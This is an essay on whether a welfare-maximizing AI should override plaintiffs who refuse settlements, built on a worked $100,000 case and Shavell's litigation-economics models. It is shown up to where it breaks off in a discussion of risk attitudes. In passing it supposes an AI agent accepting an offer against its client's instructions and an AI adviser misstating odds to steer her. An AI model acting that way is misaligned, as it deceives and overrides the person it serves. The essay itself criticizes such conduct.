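# Should welfare-maximizing AI systems override individuals who choose costly, risky contests?

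## The question and a worked case

People in a legal dispute can reach a settlement, an agreement that ends the dispute without a judgment, or they can ask a judge or jury to decide. In criminal courts, the usual bargain starts with a plea offer, which gives a defendant a lighter charge or sentence for pleading guilty instead of going to trial. Trials are one kind of costly contest, a dispute that rivals resolve by spending resources to win, with an uncertain result. Some people turn down a decent offer and insist on the contest, at some risk to themselves and considerable expense to others. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that aimed to maximize total welfare, the sum of everyone's well-being, would have a reason to stop some of them. The question is whether it should.

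Suppose a woman sues a former business partner for $100,000, and both sides put her chance of winning at 50%. A trial would cost each of them $20,000 in legal fees, which neither can recover from the other, and it would cost the public $10,000 for judges, clerks and courtrooms. On average, a trial would bring her $30,000, which is half the claim minus her fees, and cost him $70,000, which is half the claim plus his fees. Any payment between those two figures, known as the settlement range, would leave both better off than a trial. He offers $45,000, and she refuses.

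| | Settlement at $45,000 | Trial, on average | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | +$45,000 | +$30,000 | −$15,000 |
| Defendant | −$45,000 | −$70,000 | −$25,000 |
| Public | $0 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Total | $0 | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |

On average, her refusal costs her $15,000 and other people $35,000. The $50,000 total equals the cost of the trial, because an award only moves money between the parties. At trial the defendant pays her an average of $5,000 more than he offered, but his loss cancels her gain. She will either gain $80,000 or lose $20,000, so a plaintiff who dislikes risk has even more reason to take the offer.

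### What if she wants to be heard?

On these figures she looks foolish. But being heard and judged may be worth something to her apart from the result. Her hearing value, v, is that worth in dollars. Why people value a hearing is a separate question from how much they value it. We also assume for now that nobody outside the case gains anything from the trial, which is a strong assumption. The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, models a welfare-maximizing planner who settles every case worth bringing, but he notes that the model omits two benefits of trials, the development of the law and public confidence in the courts.

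If hearing value (v) is counted, refusing the offer changes her own welfare by v − $15,000 and the total by v − $50,000. Refusing therefore lowers both when v is below $15,000, raises her welfare but lowers the total when v is between $15,000 and $50,000, and raises both when v is above $50,000.

- **v below $15,000.** Refusing is a mistake by her own lights. At v = $5,000 she gives up $45,000 for a trial worth $35,000 to her.
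- **v from $15,000 to $50,000.** Refusing serves her and lowers the total. At v = $30,000 she gains $15,000 while others lose $35,000, a net loss of $20,000. This is the conflict zone.
- **v above $50,000.** Her gain outweighs everyone else's loss, so she and a system that adds up welfare would both choose the trial. The defendant and the taxpayers are still $35,000 worse off.

The $15,000 boundary depends on the offer. If the defendant had offered $60,000, refusing would be a mistake for any v below $30,000. The $50,000 boundary is the cost of the trial, so it doesn't change with the offer.

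It would also be unfair to blame her for every trial in the conflict zone. At v = $30,000, a trial is worth $60,000 to her, and the defendant would pay up to $70,000 to avoid one, so an offer of $65,000 would suit them both. An offer that suits both exists until v reaches $40,000, the sum of the two sides' fees. Below that point, his low offer contributes to a trial as much as her insistence does, and a system designed to raise the total could start by asking him for more money. Between $40,000 and $50,000, he would not willingly pay enough to satisfy her, and a trial lowers the total only because it costs the public $10,000.

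### Welfare, and what counts towards it

The standard economic definition of welfare includes a person's wish to be heard. Shavell and his Harvard colleague Louis Kaplow are among the firmest defenders of welfarism, the view that outcomes should be judged only by how well off they leave individuals. In *Fairness Versus Welfare* (2003), they define well-being to include anything a person values, even a taste for fairness, at whatever weight the person gives it, so v counts. Welfarists give principles no weight beyond their effect on well-being, and Kaplow and Shavell apply this to the right to a day in court.

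In their notation, a welfarist ranks a situation x by a function W(x) = F(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ), where each U is one person's well-being and nothing else enters. The utilitarian version adds the U's. Someone who believes that the plaintiff has a right to her trial, whatever the effects, needs a function that also depends directly on x, F(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ, x). This person and the welfarist can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what to do.

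Adding the dollar figures amounts to adding welfare only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and a dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, as Kaplow and Shavell (1999) observe in *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*. If the plaintiff is poor and the defendant is a large insurer, the sum changes, and the change could be large. They add that when people misjudge what is good for them, the analysis should use their actual well-being. Hearing value is therefore what the hearing would actually be worth to the plaintiff, which may differ from what she expects.

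Under the Pareto principle, a weaker test than the sum, one option is better than another if everyone is better off under it. (A stronger version requires only that somebody gain and nobody lose.) When v is below $15,000, the plaintiff, the defendant and the public are all better off with the settlement than with a trial, so anyone who accepts the principle must judge the settlement better, with no need to add one person's welfare to another's. In the conflict zone, the principle doesn't rank the two options, because the plaintiff would be worse off settling. Preferring the settlement there requires weighing her loss against other people's gain.

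### Two reasons for overriding her

To override someone is to replace that person's decision with another. Informing the plaintiff, advising her or charging her for the trial leaves the decision with her. A system that maximizes total welfare and can override her would apply one rule: settle if v is below $50,000. That rule doesn't include the $15,000 boundary, but overriding her when v is below $15,000 needs a different defence from overriding her when v is between $15,000 and $50,000.

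Below it, overriding her can be for her own good, which makes it paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* says that X acts paternalistically towards Y when X interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, without Y's consent, and only because X believes that this will benefit Y. Philosophers disagree about how much paternalism to allow. A soft paternalist would interfere only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. In John Stuart Mill's example, a bystander who cannot warn a man about to step onto a broken bridge may hold him back, but must let him go if he knows about the damage and still wants to cross. Philosophers also disagree about which mistakes to correct. A weak paternalist would correct errors about facts and means, while a strong one would also correct a person's ends. Either could correct the plaintiff if she wrongly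 believes that her odds are 80%, but only a strong paternalist would object if she simply cares about being heard more than an observer thinks sensible.

None of this helps in the conflict zone. Forcing a settlement on her at v = $30,000 leaves her $15,000 worse off, so it can't be defended as being for her own good. The defence has to rest on the externality, the $35,000 cost of her choice that falls on other people. Writers on public health have long distinguished these two defences. *Public health*, a 2007 British report from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, treats harm to others as usually the strongest ground for intervening and rejects coercion whose only aim is to make adults healthier. It quotes Mill's line that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." The analogy with a lawsuit is imperfect, because the plaintiff imposes her costs by using a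 legal procedure open to her, against a man who may well owe her the money. It is far from obvious that this is harm in Mill's sense.

When v is below $15,000, both defences are available and easy to confuse. If the other people's costs vanished, she would still lose $10,000 by refusing at v = $5,000, so the paternalist's argument would still apply. At v = $30,000, there would be no argument left for stopping her.

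### Four roles for a machine

What an AI system can do depends on its role. It might advise the plaintiff on what a trial is likely to bring. It might act for her, with authority to negotiate and accept an offer. It might manage a court's resources, assigning judges and dates across thousands of cases, including hers. Or it might be the decision-maker, with the power to rule on the claim or impose terms.

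The last of these already exists in a narrow form. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association-International Centre for Dispute Resolution (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced an AI arbitrator, overseen by people, for two-party construction cases decided on documents alone. The institution trained the tool on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and its use is voluntary. A system that decides whether a person may have a contest at all would have more power than this arbitrator, which decides who wins a contest that both parties have brought to it.

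The roles also carry different duties. A court manager has a duty to everyone in the queue, so weighing the plaintiff's case against other people's is part of the job. Her own agent is supposed to act on her behalf. If it accepts the $45,000 against her instructions because doing so raises total welfare, it betrays her as well as overriding her.

### From informing to overriding

There are several steps between leaving the plaintiff alone and deciding for her. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' intervention ladder is a well-known scale of such steps in public health. The 2022 version, in the Council's *Responding to public health threats*, runs from doing nothing, through monitoring, providing information, making the safer choice easier and presenting it as the norm, to restricting choice and finally removing it. Hampshire County Council's *The Ladder of Intervention* lists the 2007 steps,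 which include disincentives such as cigarette taxes and charges for driving into city centres. Five steps suit the plaintiff's case.

1. **Informing.** The system tells her the odds, the costs and the $15,000 that she stands to lose on average.
2. **Persuading.** It argues for the settlement, or presents it as what sensible people do.
3. **Charging.** It makes her pay for some or all of what the trial costs others. A charge of $35,000 would leave a trial worthwhile to her only if v exceeded $50,000, so her own choice would then match the total.
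4. **Delaying.** It moves her case down the queue, which makes a trial worth less to her without forbidding it.
5. **Deciding in her place.** It accepts the offer for her or closes the case.

Only the fifth is overriding in the strict sense, though the boundaries are not sharp. A wealthy plaintiff can pay a $35,000 charge that would keep a poor one from going ahead. The Nuffield Council similarly concedes that a measure its own scale classes as restricting choice may in practice remove it.

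Dishonest advice is harder to classify. Suppose v is $30,000, so that an honest forecast makes the trial worth $60,000 to her, but her adviser reports a 30% chance of winning when it believes 50%. The trial now seems to be worth $40,000, and she takes the $45,000. Although she signed the papers herself, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists lying and withholding information to which a person has a right among the clear cases of interference. The adviser's lie has the same effect as the fifth step, though it looks like the first.

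Honest information may not belong on a scale of intrusions. *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) criticizes the Nuffield version for assuming that people are most autonomous when everyone leaves them alone, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which some interventions add to autonomy. This seems right for the plaintiff, because if she has badly misjudged her odds, an accurate forecast gives her more control over the outcome.

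The Nuffield Council would have decision-makers choose a rung by weighing the harm and who bears it, the certainty of the evidence, the intrusiveness of the measure and the views of the people affected. Certainty is difficult here because the fees are documented but v is private to her, and whether her choice is reasonable or a mistake depends on v.

### How rare trials are

Few people in the United States go to trial, as this plaintiff plans to. Shavell reports that about 90% of cases in state courts, and over 99% in federal courts, end without one. He warns against reading those figures as settlement rates, because plaintiffs often drop their cases and courts often dismiss or transfer them. But studies of filed cases also understate settlement, because they miss the many disputes that settle before anybody files.

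The federal figure is well supported. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* shows 1,681 trials among the 407,379 civil cases that ended in fiscal 2025, or 0.4%, down from 4.3% in 1990. "Other personal injury" suits under diversity jurisdiction (mostly between citizens of different states) lower the recent rate, because they account for 162,125 of those cases and only 115 of the trials, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. Without them, the rate is still only about 0.6%.

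State figures are much rougher. Missouri's circuit courts disposed of 13.7% of their civil cases by bench trial (a trial before a judge alone) in fiscal 2024, according to Missouri Courts. The Oregon Judicial Department's *State Trial Courts Cases Tried Analysis* gives 0.37% for 2025. The gap probably has more to do with which cases each state handles and what it counts as a trial than with how determined its litigants are to go to trial. Juries resolved no more than 0.28% of civil cases in any reporting state in 2024, according to *How Low Can They Go?* by the advocacy group Center for Justice & Democracy.

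The best data on what happens to the rest are a decade old, and they support Shavell's warning. The National Center for State Courts (2015) examined 925,344 civil cases that ended in 2012 and 2013 in ten urban counties. Trials, summary judgments and binding arbitration together accounted for 4%. Another 46% ended in judgments, most of them probably by default because the defendant never answered. A third ended in dismissal, some possibly after a settlement, and the courts explicitly recorded a settlement in just 10%. Three-quarters of all judgments were for less than $5,200, so a $100,000 claim is large for these courts.

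Criminal cases follow the same pattern. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime* shows guilty pleas in 97.7% of 66,662 federal cases in fiscal 2025 and trials in 2.3%, though 25.2% of murder cases went to trial. The data cover only sentenced defendants, so acquittals are missing, and some defendants plead guilty without any offer. Neither the civil nor the criminal tables record refused offers, so we can't tell from them how many people who went to trial had turned down something like the plaintiff's $45,000.

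## How one person's trial imposes costs on others

The plaintiff's refusal to settle costs other people $35,000, but that gives her no reason to settle because she doesn't pay it. Shavell, who has written about this mismatch since the early 1980s, adds a benefit missing from the worked case, that people take more care to avoid causing harm when they expect lawsuits.

*The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell 1997) identifies two externalities that separate private from social incentives to litigate. A litigant ignores the legal costs that her decision forces on others, which is a negative externality. She also ignores the decision's effect on deterrence and some other social benefits, which is a positive one. Both arise when people decide whether to sue, whether to settle and how much to spend on a trial. Because the two externalities have opposite effects,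 people left to themselves may litigate too much or too little, and we can't tell which from the expense of trials.

A trial's costs to others are easier to see than its benefits to them. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, notes that the parties don't pay for judges' salaries, jurors' time or the use of court buildings. They therefore save less by settling than society does, and may go to trial too often. These court costs are the $10,000 in the worked case. The other side's legal fees are usually larger. Shavell cites a figure that victims in American tort cases, which concern injuries and other civil wrongs, paid about 52% of the two sides' combined legal costs in 2000. A victim deciding whether to sue would therefore have overlooked nearly half of the legal fees, as well as the court costs.

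### Too few suits, and too many

Two examples in Shavell's *The Level of Litigation* (1999) show how private choice can lead to too many lawsuits or too few. In both, a lawsuit costs each side $125.

In the first, someone is about to cause $100 of harm and could prevent it by spending $1. A victim would have to spend $125 to collect $100, so she won't sue. The injurer knows this, so he doesn't spend the dollar, and the harm occurs. If victims were willing to sue at a loss, the threat of a suit would lead him to spend the dollar. There would then be no harm and no suit, and the cost to society would be $1 instead of $100.

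In the second example, the harm is $500 and nobody can prevent it. A victim can collect $500 by spending $125 on a suit, so she sues. Her award only moves money from one person to another, and the suit makes no future victim safer. Because the two sides spend $250 on lawyers, each suit lowers total welfare.

One could reply that the second victim's compensation matters in itself, but Shavell argues that insurance can compensate people much more cheaply than courts can. That seems right for people who have insurance. Where insurance is unavailable, his 2003 text counts compensation as a social benefit of suits.

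Most disputes lie between these extremes, because suits prevent some harm and cost something. Shavell (1981), in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, gives a simple test for them. Let L be the loss that a victim might suffer, p the chance of it if potential injurers take no precautions, q the lower chance if they do, and c the cost of the precautions. Let a and b be the legal expenses of the victim and the injurer. If an injurer must pay for any loss he causes, then:

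- a victim sues if a < L
- suits lower total costs if q(a + b) < (p − q)L − c

The left side of the second line is the expected legal bill, and the right side is the harm prevented minus the cost of preventing it. The first test has little in common with the second because it includes neither the injurer's legal expenses nor anything about prevention.

A lawsuit can cost society more than it saves, even when the threat of it deters harm. Suppose a potential injurer can spend $50 on precautions that cut the probability of a $1,000 loss from 20% to 10%, and that a suit costs each side $300. Because victims sue, potential injurers take the precautions. This prevents $100 of expected losses for $50, a net gain of $50, but the expected legal bill is 10% of $600, or $60. Society would be $10 better off per potential injurer if nobody could sue.

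The economist Thomas Miceli reaches the same conclusion with a different example in *The Social versus Private Incentive to Sue* (2008). He assumes that victims' losses are spread evenly between zero and $1,000 and that suing costs $350, so 65% of victims sue. In one version, the expected legal costs are 67 cents per potential injurer and the deterrence benefit is 56 cents, so the suits aren't worth having. In the other, precautions are twice as productive, the legal costs fall to 33 cents and the benefit rises to $1.18. Because 65% of victims sue in both versions, people's eagerness to litigate is poor evidence of whether their lawsuits benefit society.

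Which kinds of harm lead to too many lawsuits and which to too few is largely guesswork. Shavell suspects in the 2003 text that Americans bring too many suits over car accidents and defective products. Drivers already have strong reasons to avoid crashes, and manufacturers lose customers when their products hurt people, so liability may add little deterrence. He acknowledges that research on deterrence in these two areas is sparse. He also describes a case in which people sue too little, where a factory's smoke makes the neighbours' paint peel. The factory could fix the problem with cheap scrubbers, but no single neighbour would find a suit worthwhile.

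### The dictator's threshold

The 1999 paper turns these examples into a full model. Potential injurers choose how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. Liability is strict, so an injurer who loses in court pays for the harm even if he was careful. The aim is to minimize the sum of spending on care, harm from accidents, and litigation costs.

Shavell imagines a "dictator" who can order victims to sue or not to sue and who decides what injurers pay, but who can't directly control how careful injurers are. He uses the dictator as a benchmark, not a proposal. Private choices can be compared with the dictator's result, which is the best anyone could achieve while lawsuits remain expensive.

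The dictator's best policy is to have victims sue only if their harm exceeds a threshold, because in this model a suit costs the same whatever the harm, but preventing a larger harm is worth more. An injurer who is sued should bear both the harm and everyone's litigation costs, since his accident caused them.

In the main numerical example, a suit costs the victim $5,000, the injurer $8,000 and the public $3,000, for a total of $16,000. An injurer who spends x dollars on care has an accident with probability 0.05/(1 + 0.004x), which is 5% if he spends nothing. For probabilities of the form m/(1 + tx), the dictator's threshold is 1/(mt) + 2√(C/(mt)), where C is the total cost of a suit. Here the threshold is $5,000 + $17,888, or $22,888. Victims who decide for themselves sue whenever their harm exceeds $5,000.

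In one example, a victim who suffers $7,000 of harm sues and nets $2,000 after legal costs. An injurer who expects this suit would pay $15,000 after an accident, $7,000 in damages and $8,000 in legal costs, so he spends $183 on care, which cuts the risk from 5% to 2.9%. Total expected costs are then his $183 plus 2.9% of $23,000 (the $7,000 harm and $16,000 in total litigation costs), or about $847. Without suits, they would be 5% of $7,000, or $350. The threat of a suit therefore more than doubles total expected costs, even though it nearly halves the risk of an accident.

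Shavell then makes care much more productive, with an accident probability of 0.05/(1 + x), and keeps the litigation costs the same. The threshold drops to $1,151. Victims still sue only above $5,000, so there are now too few suits.

| | Care is less productive | Care is more productive |
|---|---|---|
| Victims sue if harm exceeds | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Suits lower total costs if harm exceeds | $22,888 | $1,151 |
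| Harm in the example | $7,000 | $1,500 |
| Expected total cost without suits | $350 | $75 |
| Expected total cost with suits | about $847 | about $58 |
| Correction | fee of $17,888 | subsidy of $3,849 |

In the right-hand column, $16,000 of litigation is worth threatening over $1,500 of harm, because the threat makes accidents so rare that hardly anyone has to carry it out. (The $58 assumes that injurers also pay a tax covering the other litigation costs that they cause.)

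### Why a fee can do the work of a command

The last row of the table shows how a fee can replace the dictator. A fee of $17,888 raises the victim's own cost of suing from $5,000 to $22,888, so she sues in exactly the cases where the dictator would have ordered her to. When there are too few suits, a subsidy can correct the problem by lowering her cost. Shavell notes that the state could instead prohibit suits below the threshold, which in his model has the same result as the fee.

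Outside the model, the ban and the fee differ. To enforce the ban, a court would have to measure a victim's harm before deciding whether to hear her case, though measuring harm is much of the hearing's purpose. With a fee, a victim who knows her own harm decides for herself whether to sue. The fee also leaves room for hearing value, which the model omits. A victim with $20,000 of harm who valued being heard at $10,000 would pay the $17,888 and sue. The ban would stop her, which makes it an override on the ladder of interventions, while the fee is a charge.

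The right fee can differ from the cost that a litigant imposes on other people. That cost is $11,000 in both columns of the table ($8,000 for the injurer and $3,000 for the public), but the right fee is almost $7,000 higher than that in one column, and in the other the state should pay people to sue.

Shavell explains why with the example of a government veterinarian. A farmer who must pay for the vet's time will call him only when the visit is worth more than it costs. The farmer's benefit is also society's benefit, so he will make the right decision. A litigant's benefit is mostly money from her opponent, which is not the same as the benefit to society, so charging her the full cost of the suit could discourage suits that society needs. The 1981 paper shows that, in general, no tax, subsidy or rule for shifting legal fees always produces the right suits unless it takes account of how much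 harm the suits would prevent. Miceli agrees that policymakers could correct the problem in theory but would struggle in practice, because they can't easily find out how much harm lawsuits deter.

With a fee, the state doesn't have to give orders to individuals, but it still has to estimate deterrence. Shavell thinks legislatures might be able to estimate it reasonably well for whole categories of cases, much as they took workplace injuries out of the ordinary courts. He doubts that judges could do it one case at a time. An AI system that overrode particular plaintiffs to raise total welfare would be attempting the harder, case-by-case estimate.

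### A planner that never goes to trial

Most of the expense in these models comes from trials, and settlement avoids it. When Shavell lets the parties in the $22,888 example settle, the cost of resolving a case falls from $16,000 to $7,000 and the threshold falls to $16,832, so more suits are worth bringing if they end in settlements. A welfare maximizer could therefore favor lawsuits but oppose trials, as the planner in Shavell's 2026 paper does.

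In this model, a victim must first spend money on preparation, such as finding a lawyer and gathering facts. She can then go to trial, settle or give up. The planner takes over those decisions, and if it settles, it also chooses the amount, which must fall within the settlement range.

The planner starts some suits that victims would not. Suppose an accident does $100,000 of harm, preparing a suit costs $50,000, and a victim expects to settle for $45,000. She would lose $5,000 by suing, so she doesn't. Injurers therefore take no care, accidents happen half the time, and the expected cost to society is $50,000. The planner brings the suit anyway and settles it for $150,000, which covers the harm and the preparation. Because injurers expect to pay this amount if they cause an accident, they spend about $2,640 on care. The risk of an accident falls below 2%, and the expected cost to society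 drops to less than $5,400.

The planner also drops suits that victims would bring. Suppose now that an accident has only a 1% chance of happening and that care barely reduces it. Preparation costs $25,000 and the settlement would be $90,000, so a victim gains $65,000 by suing. But the prospect of her suit doesn't change anyone's behaviour. The expected cost to society is $1,250 with suits and $1,000 without them, so the planner doesn't sue.

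The planner never goes to trial, because a settlement can always give injurers the same incentive to take care at a lower total cost. If the planner did go to trial, the injurer would pay the award plus his own trial costs. The planner could instead settle for that same sum, since it is the top of the settlement range. Injurers would pay the same amount, take the same care and cause the same number of accidents, but neither side would have to pay for a trial.

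This argument is neat, but it depends heavily on the assumptions that the victim is certain to win and to receive exactly what she lost, and that everyone is indifferent to risk and knows all the relevant facts. It also depends on the assumptions that nobody values being heard and that a trial affects the world only through the money that changes hands, so that a private payment deters as well as a public verdict.

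Under these assumptions, the injurer and the victim always settle too. The planner disagrees with them about which suits to start and how much the injurer should pay, but never about whether to hold a trial. The model therefore includes no one like the plaintiff in the worked case, who refuses a decent offer. I think the result supports overriding her much less than it first appears to.

The 1999 paper comes closer to her situation because it includes people who refuse to settle. In one version of its model, victims know how badly they were hurt and injurers don't, so an injurer makes an offer that some of the worst-hurt victims refuse. Shavell finds that it would still be best if every case settled. Injurers decide how careful to be before they know whom they will hurt, so a payment based on average harm gives them the right incentive, and a trial to establish the exact harm adds nothing.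 The state could get every case to settle by taxing trials. However, the model includes no value for refusing beyond the money.

But the same paper sketches a case in which some trials are worth having. Suppose only a trial can distinguish people who caused harm from people who merely seem to have. If victims ask everyone for the same small settlement, everyone pays, which may be cheaper for the real culprits than taking care. Sending even a small fraction of cases to trial would make the culprits pay more on average, which could be enough to make them take care. In the worked case, both sides put the plaintiff's chances at 50%, so the proof that assumes the winner is certain doesn't apply.

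Shavell is cautious about putting the planner's policy into practice. Courts would have to judge how much potential injurers could reduce the risk and how much the threat of litigation would push them to do so, and he says courts would often be unfit to judge this. He is more optimistic about setting the amount of a settlement, which in his model requires only an estimate of the harm and of the costs before settlement. He also thinks that, given the public benefits of trials that his model omits, a non-negligible share of cases might belong in court even where both parties would rather settle.

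### Why a forced settlement needs a price

The planner's choice of settlement amount affects deterrence. In the worked case, a trial costs the defendant $70,000 on average. A $70,000 settlement would cost him the same and give other people in his position about the same reason to behave well. A $45,000 settlement would cost him $25,000 less, so a system that forced the plaintiff to accept his $45,000 offer would save the cost of the trial but weaken deterrence. Whether weaker deterrence would be bad depends on how much deterrence there should be, but the planner's proof can't be used to defend this settlement.

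A worse problem is that overriding plaintiffs could lower the offers they receive. The defendant offers $45,000 only because the plaintiff could take him to trial. In the 2026 model, a victim whose trial would cost her more than the award receives nothing, because the injurer knows she would not go to trial. If defendants knew that a machine would accept every offer on a plaintiff's behalf, they would also know she would not go to trial, and the next defendant might offer $500.

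Shavell calls it a paradox that an important reason for having trials is to give victims the threat that produces settlements. The threat can work even if very few people carry it out, as long as they are able to. A system that took away the plaintiff's power to refuse a settlement would have to replace that threat, presumably by deciding for itself what the defendant should pay, and it would then be judging her claim.

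### How much of the prize a contest consumes

So far the cost of a trial has been a fixed number. Economists who study contests try to explain what determines it. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, includes litigation among its examples, alongside lobbying and political advertising.

In the standard model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the plaintiff spends A, the defendant spends B and the prize is worth V, the plaintiff's expected gain is V × A/(A + B) − A. She keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to her expected winnings, which happens when V × B/(A + B)² = 1. The defendant's condition is the same with A and B swapped. Together, these conditions imply that each side spends V/4, so the two sides spend half the value of the prize between them.

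For a $100,000 claim, this means each side spends $25,000, a little more than the $20,000 in the worked case. Each side still has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if both had spent one dollar. The negative externality also operates inside the trial, because every dollar one side spends lowers the other side's chances. For example, each party may hire an expert, only for the two equally convincing reports to cancel out.

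Trials differ from this model because the better case is supposed to have an advantage however much each side spends on lawyers. In *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game*, Farmer and Pecorino (1999) let both the merits of a case and the spending affect its outcome. In *Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019) add the standard of proof, which is how strong the plaintiff's evidence has to be.

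In the 2019 model, both sides spend the same amount even if one has a much better case, and they spend more the closer the contest is. In the basic version, if the plaintiff's chance of winning is P, each side spends P × (1 − P) of the stake. At 50% that is a quarter each, as before. At 90% it is 9% each, so together they spend 18% of the stake rather than half. Guerra and colleagues find that the two sides spend half the stake only in a narrow range of evenly balanced cases, and they say that real litigation costs rarely reach that level. The share can be higher if extra spending is unusually effective at winning cases.

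Corchón concludes that a planner who cares about social welfare would stop many contests that produce nothing of value, such as fights over monopoly rights, but might subsidize others, such as races to invent something. He puts litigation, and so the plaintiff's trial, in the group that produces nothing. This seems hasty given what Shavell shows about deterrence. The spending inside a trial may be mostly wasteful, but the possibility of a trial can prevent a great deal of harm, and someone who looked only at the contest would miss that.

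### What free bargaining does to the conflict

If the offer is fixed at $45,000, the conflict zone covers hearing values (v) from $15,000 to $50,000. But the defendant can raise his offer, and he gains by going as high as $70,000 if that keeps him out of court.

If the two sides settle whenever a deal would suit them both, they go to trial only when v exceeds $40,000, their combined legal fees.

| Hearing value | Better for her if the offer stays at $45,000 | Result of free bargaining | Higher total |
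|---|---|---|---|
| Below $15,000 | Settlement | Settlement | Settlement |
| $15,000 to $40,000 | Trial | Settlement | Settlement |
| $40,000 to $50,000 | Trial | Trial | Settlement |
| Above $50,000 | Trial | Trial | Trial |

The range in which her choice conflicts with total welfare shrinks from $35,000 to $10,000, exactly the trial's cost to the public. If her legal fees are a, his are b and the public's cost is g, the parties go to trial when v > a + b, and a trial raises total welfare when v > a + b + g. The size of the claim and the odds of winning cancel out if both sides agree about them, so the range equals g whatever the other numbers are.

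Free bargaining also reduces the most that her refusal could lower the total. With a fixed offer, the largest loss is $35,000, when v is just above $15,000, compared with $10,000 under free bargaining, when v is just above $40,000.

Shavell (2003) argues that people who sign a contract can agree in advance to settle disputes cheaply, for example by arbitration, so their incentive to sue may be roughly in line with society's, except where the state's costs are concerned. Strangers in a car crash can't make such an agreement beforehand. If the plaintiff's claim arises from a partnership agreement, she and the defendant could have bargained both before and after the dispute arose.

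Free bargaining also changes the right charge for a trial. With the offer stuck at $45,000, aligning her choice with the total took a $35,000 charge. If the parties can bargain, a $10,000 charge on either of them is enough. If she pays it, a trial is worth $10,000 less to her. If he pays it, he will offer up to $80,000 to avoid a trial. Either way, they go to trial only when v exceeds $50,000. A $35,000 charge paid to the treasury would now be too high, because it would prevent a trial unless v exceeded $75,000, ruling out some trials that raise the total.

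All of this assumes that outsiders gain nothing from the trial. Suppose a trial would prevent $20,000 more harm to other people than a settlement would. A trial would then raise total welfare whenever v exceeded $30,000, but the parties would still settle as long as v was no more than $40,000. If v fell between those figures, a welfare maximizer would want to force a trial on two people who had both agreed to settle. Anyone who thinks that total welfare justifies stopping the plaintiff's trial should be prepared to accept forcing this one.

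The bargaining result is also idealized. At v = $35,000, the defendant would have to pay at least $65,000 to settle a claim worth $50,000 on average, and he has only her word for how much she wants to be heard. She would gain by exaggerating, and he has reason to suspect she is, so they may go to court even though a deal would have suited them both.

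## Why people refuse settlements and how often they lose by it

The plaintiff turned down $45,000 for a trial worth $30,000 on average, not counting any value she places on being heard. She may have overrated her chances, known something the defendant didn't, liked the gamble, or wanted something besides money. *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014) lists optimism, private information and the wish for a day in court among the reasons negotiations fail, and other writers add attitudes to risk. Only misplaced optimism is clearly a mistake, so a system designed to promote her welfare would need information about why she refused.

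### Optimism and private information

Two people can both expect to do well at trial. Let p₁ be the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning, p₂ the defendant's estimate of the same chance, V the size of the claim, and a and b the two sides' legal fees. She will take no less than p₁V − a, and he will pay no more than p₂V + b. The settlement range vanishes when

(p₁ − p₂)V > a + b

In the worked case, the two estimates would have to differ by more than 40 percentage points for the dispute to go to trial. If she puts her chance at 75% and he puts it at 30%, she wants at least $55,000 and he will pay at most $50,000. If the claim were $1 million and the fees stayed the same, a gap of just over four points would be enough.

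Refusing a particular offer takes less optimism. A trial looks better to her than $45,000 if she thinks her chance of winning is above 65%.

People with accurate beliefs can also end up at trial when one side knows more than the other. In Bebchuk's model (*Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, 1984), the defendant knows how likely he is to lose and the plaintiff doesn't. She makes a single demand, which defendants with weak cases pay and defendants with strong cases refuse. She could ask for so little that every defendant would pay, but she may do better by asking for more and accepting some risk of trial.

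The same logic applies with the roles reversed, which fits the worked case. Suppose the plaintiff knows how strong her evidence is, while the defendant knows only that her chance of winning is between 25% and 75%, with every value equally likely. He would have to offer $55,000 to be sure of settling. If he offers $45,000, plaintiffs with a chance below 65% accept. The remaining fifth go to trial, where they cost him an average of $90,000 each. His expected cost is 0.8 × $45,000 + 0.2 × $90,000, or $54,000, and no other offer has a lower expected cost.

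An offer of $45,000 is sensible, but one plaintiff in five is right to refuse it. Those who refuse have a 70% chance of winning on average, which makes a trial worth $50,000 to them. An observer who assumed each had the 50% average for all plaintiffs would wrongly conclude that they were giving up $15,000.

A plaintiff can't solve the problem just by telling the defendant that her evidence is strong, because a plaintiff with weak evidence would say the same. Daughety and Reinganum describe a 1986 model by Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde in which the plaintiff knows her losses and makes the demand. The defendant has to reject high demands more often than low ones, since otherwise people with small losses would inflate theirs. As a result, every type of plaintiff sometimes goes to trial, even those whose demands match their losses. By contrast, in a 1989 model by Joel Sobel, requiring the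 defendant to reveal his information always reduces the chance of a trial and leaves the decision with the parties.

### Risk, and aims other than money

At trial, the plaintiff will either gain $80,000 or lose $20,000. To refuse $45,000 out of a liking for risk alone, she would have to value this gamble at $15,000 more than its average payoff. The law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski attributes such choices to framing, which means that people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. A plaintiff usually chooses between a sure gain and a gamble, so if he is right, such a strong liking for risk would be unusual in her. A defendant usually chooses between a sure loss and a gamble. If he likes his chance of paying only $20,000 so much that he treats the trial as a $50,000 cost rather than a $70,000 one, he will offer no more than $50,000. A liking for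 risk therefore seems to explain low offers better than it explains refusals.

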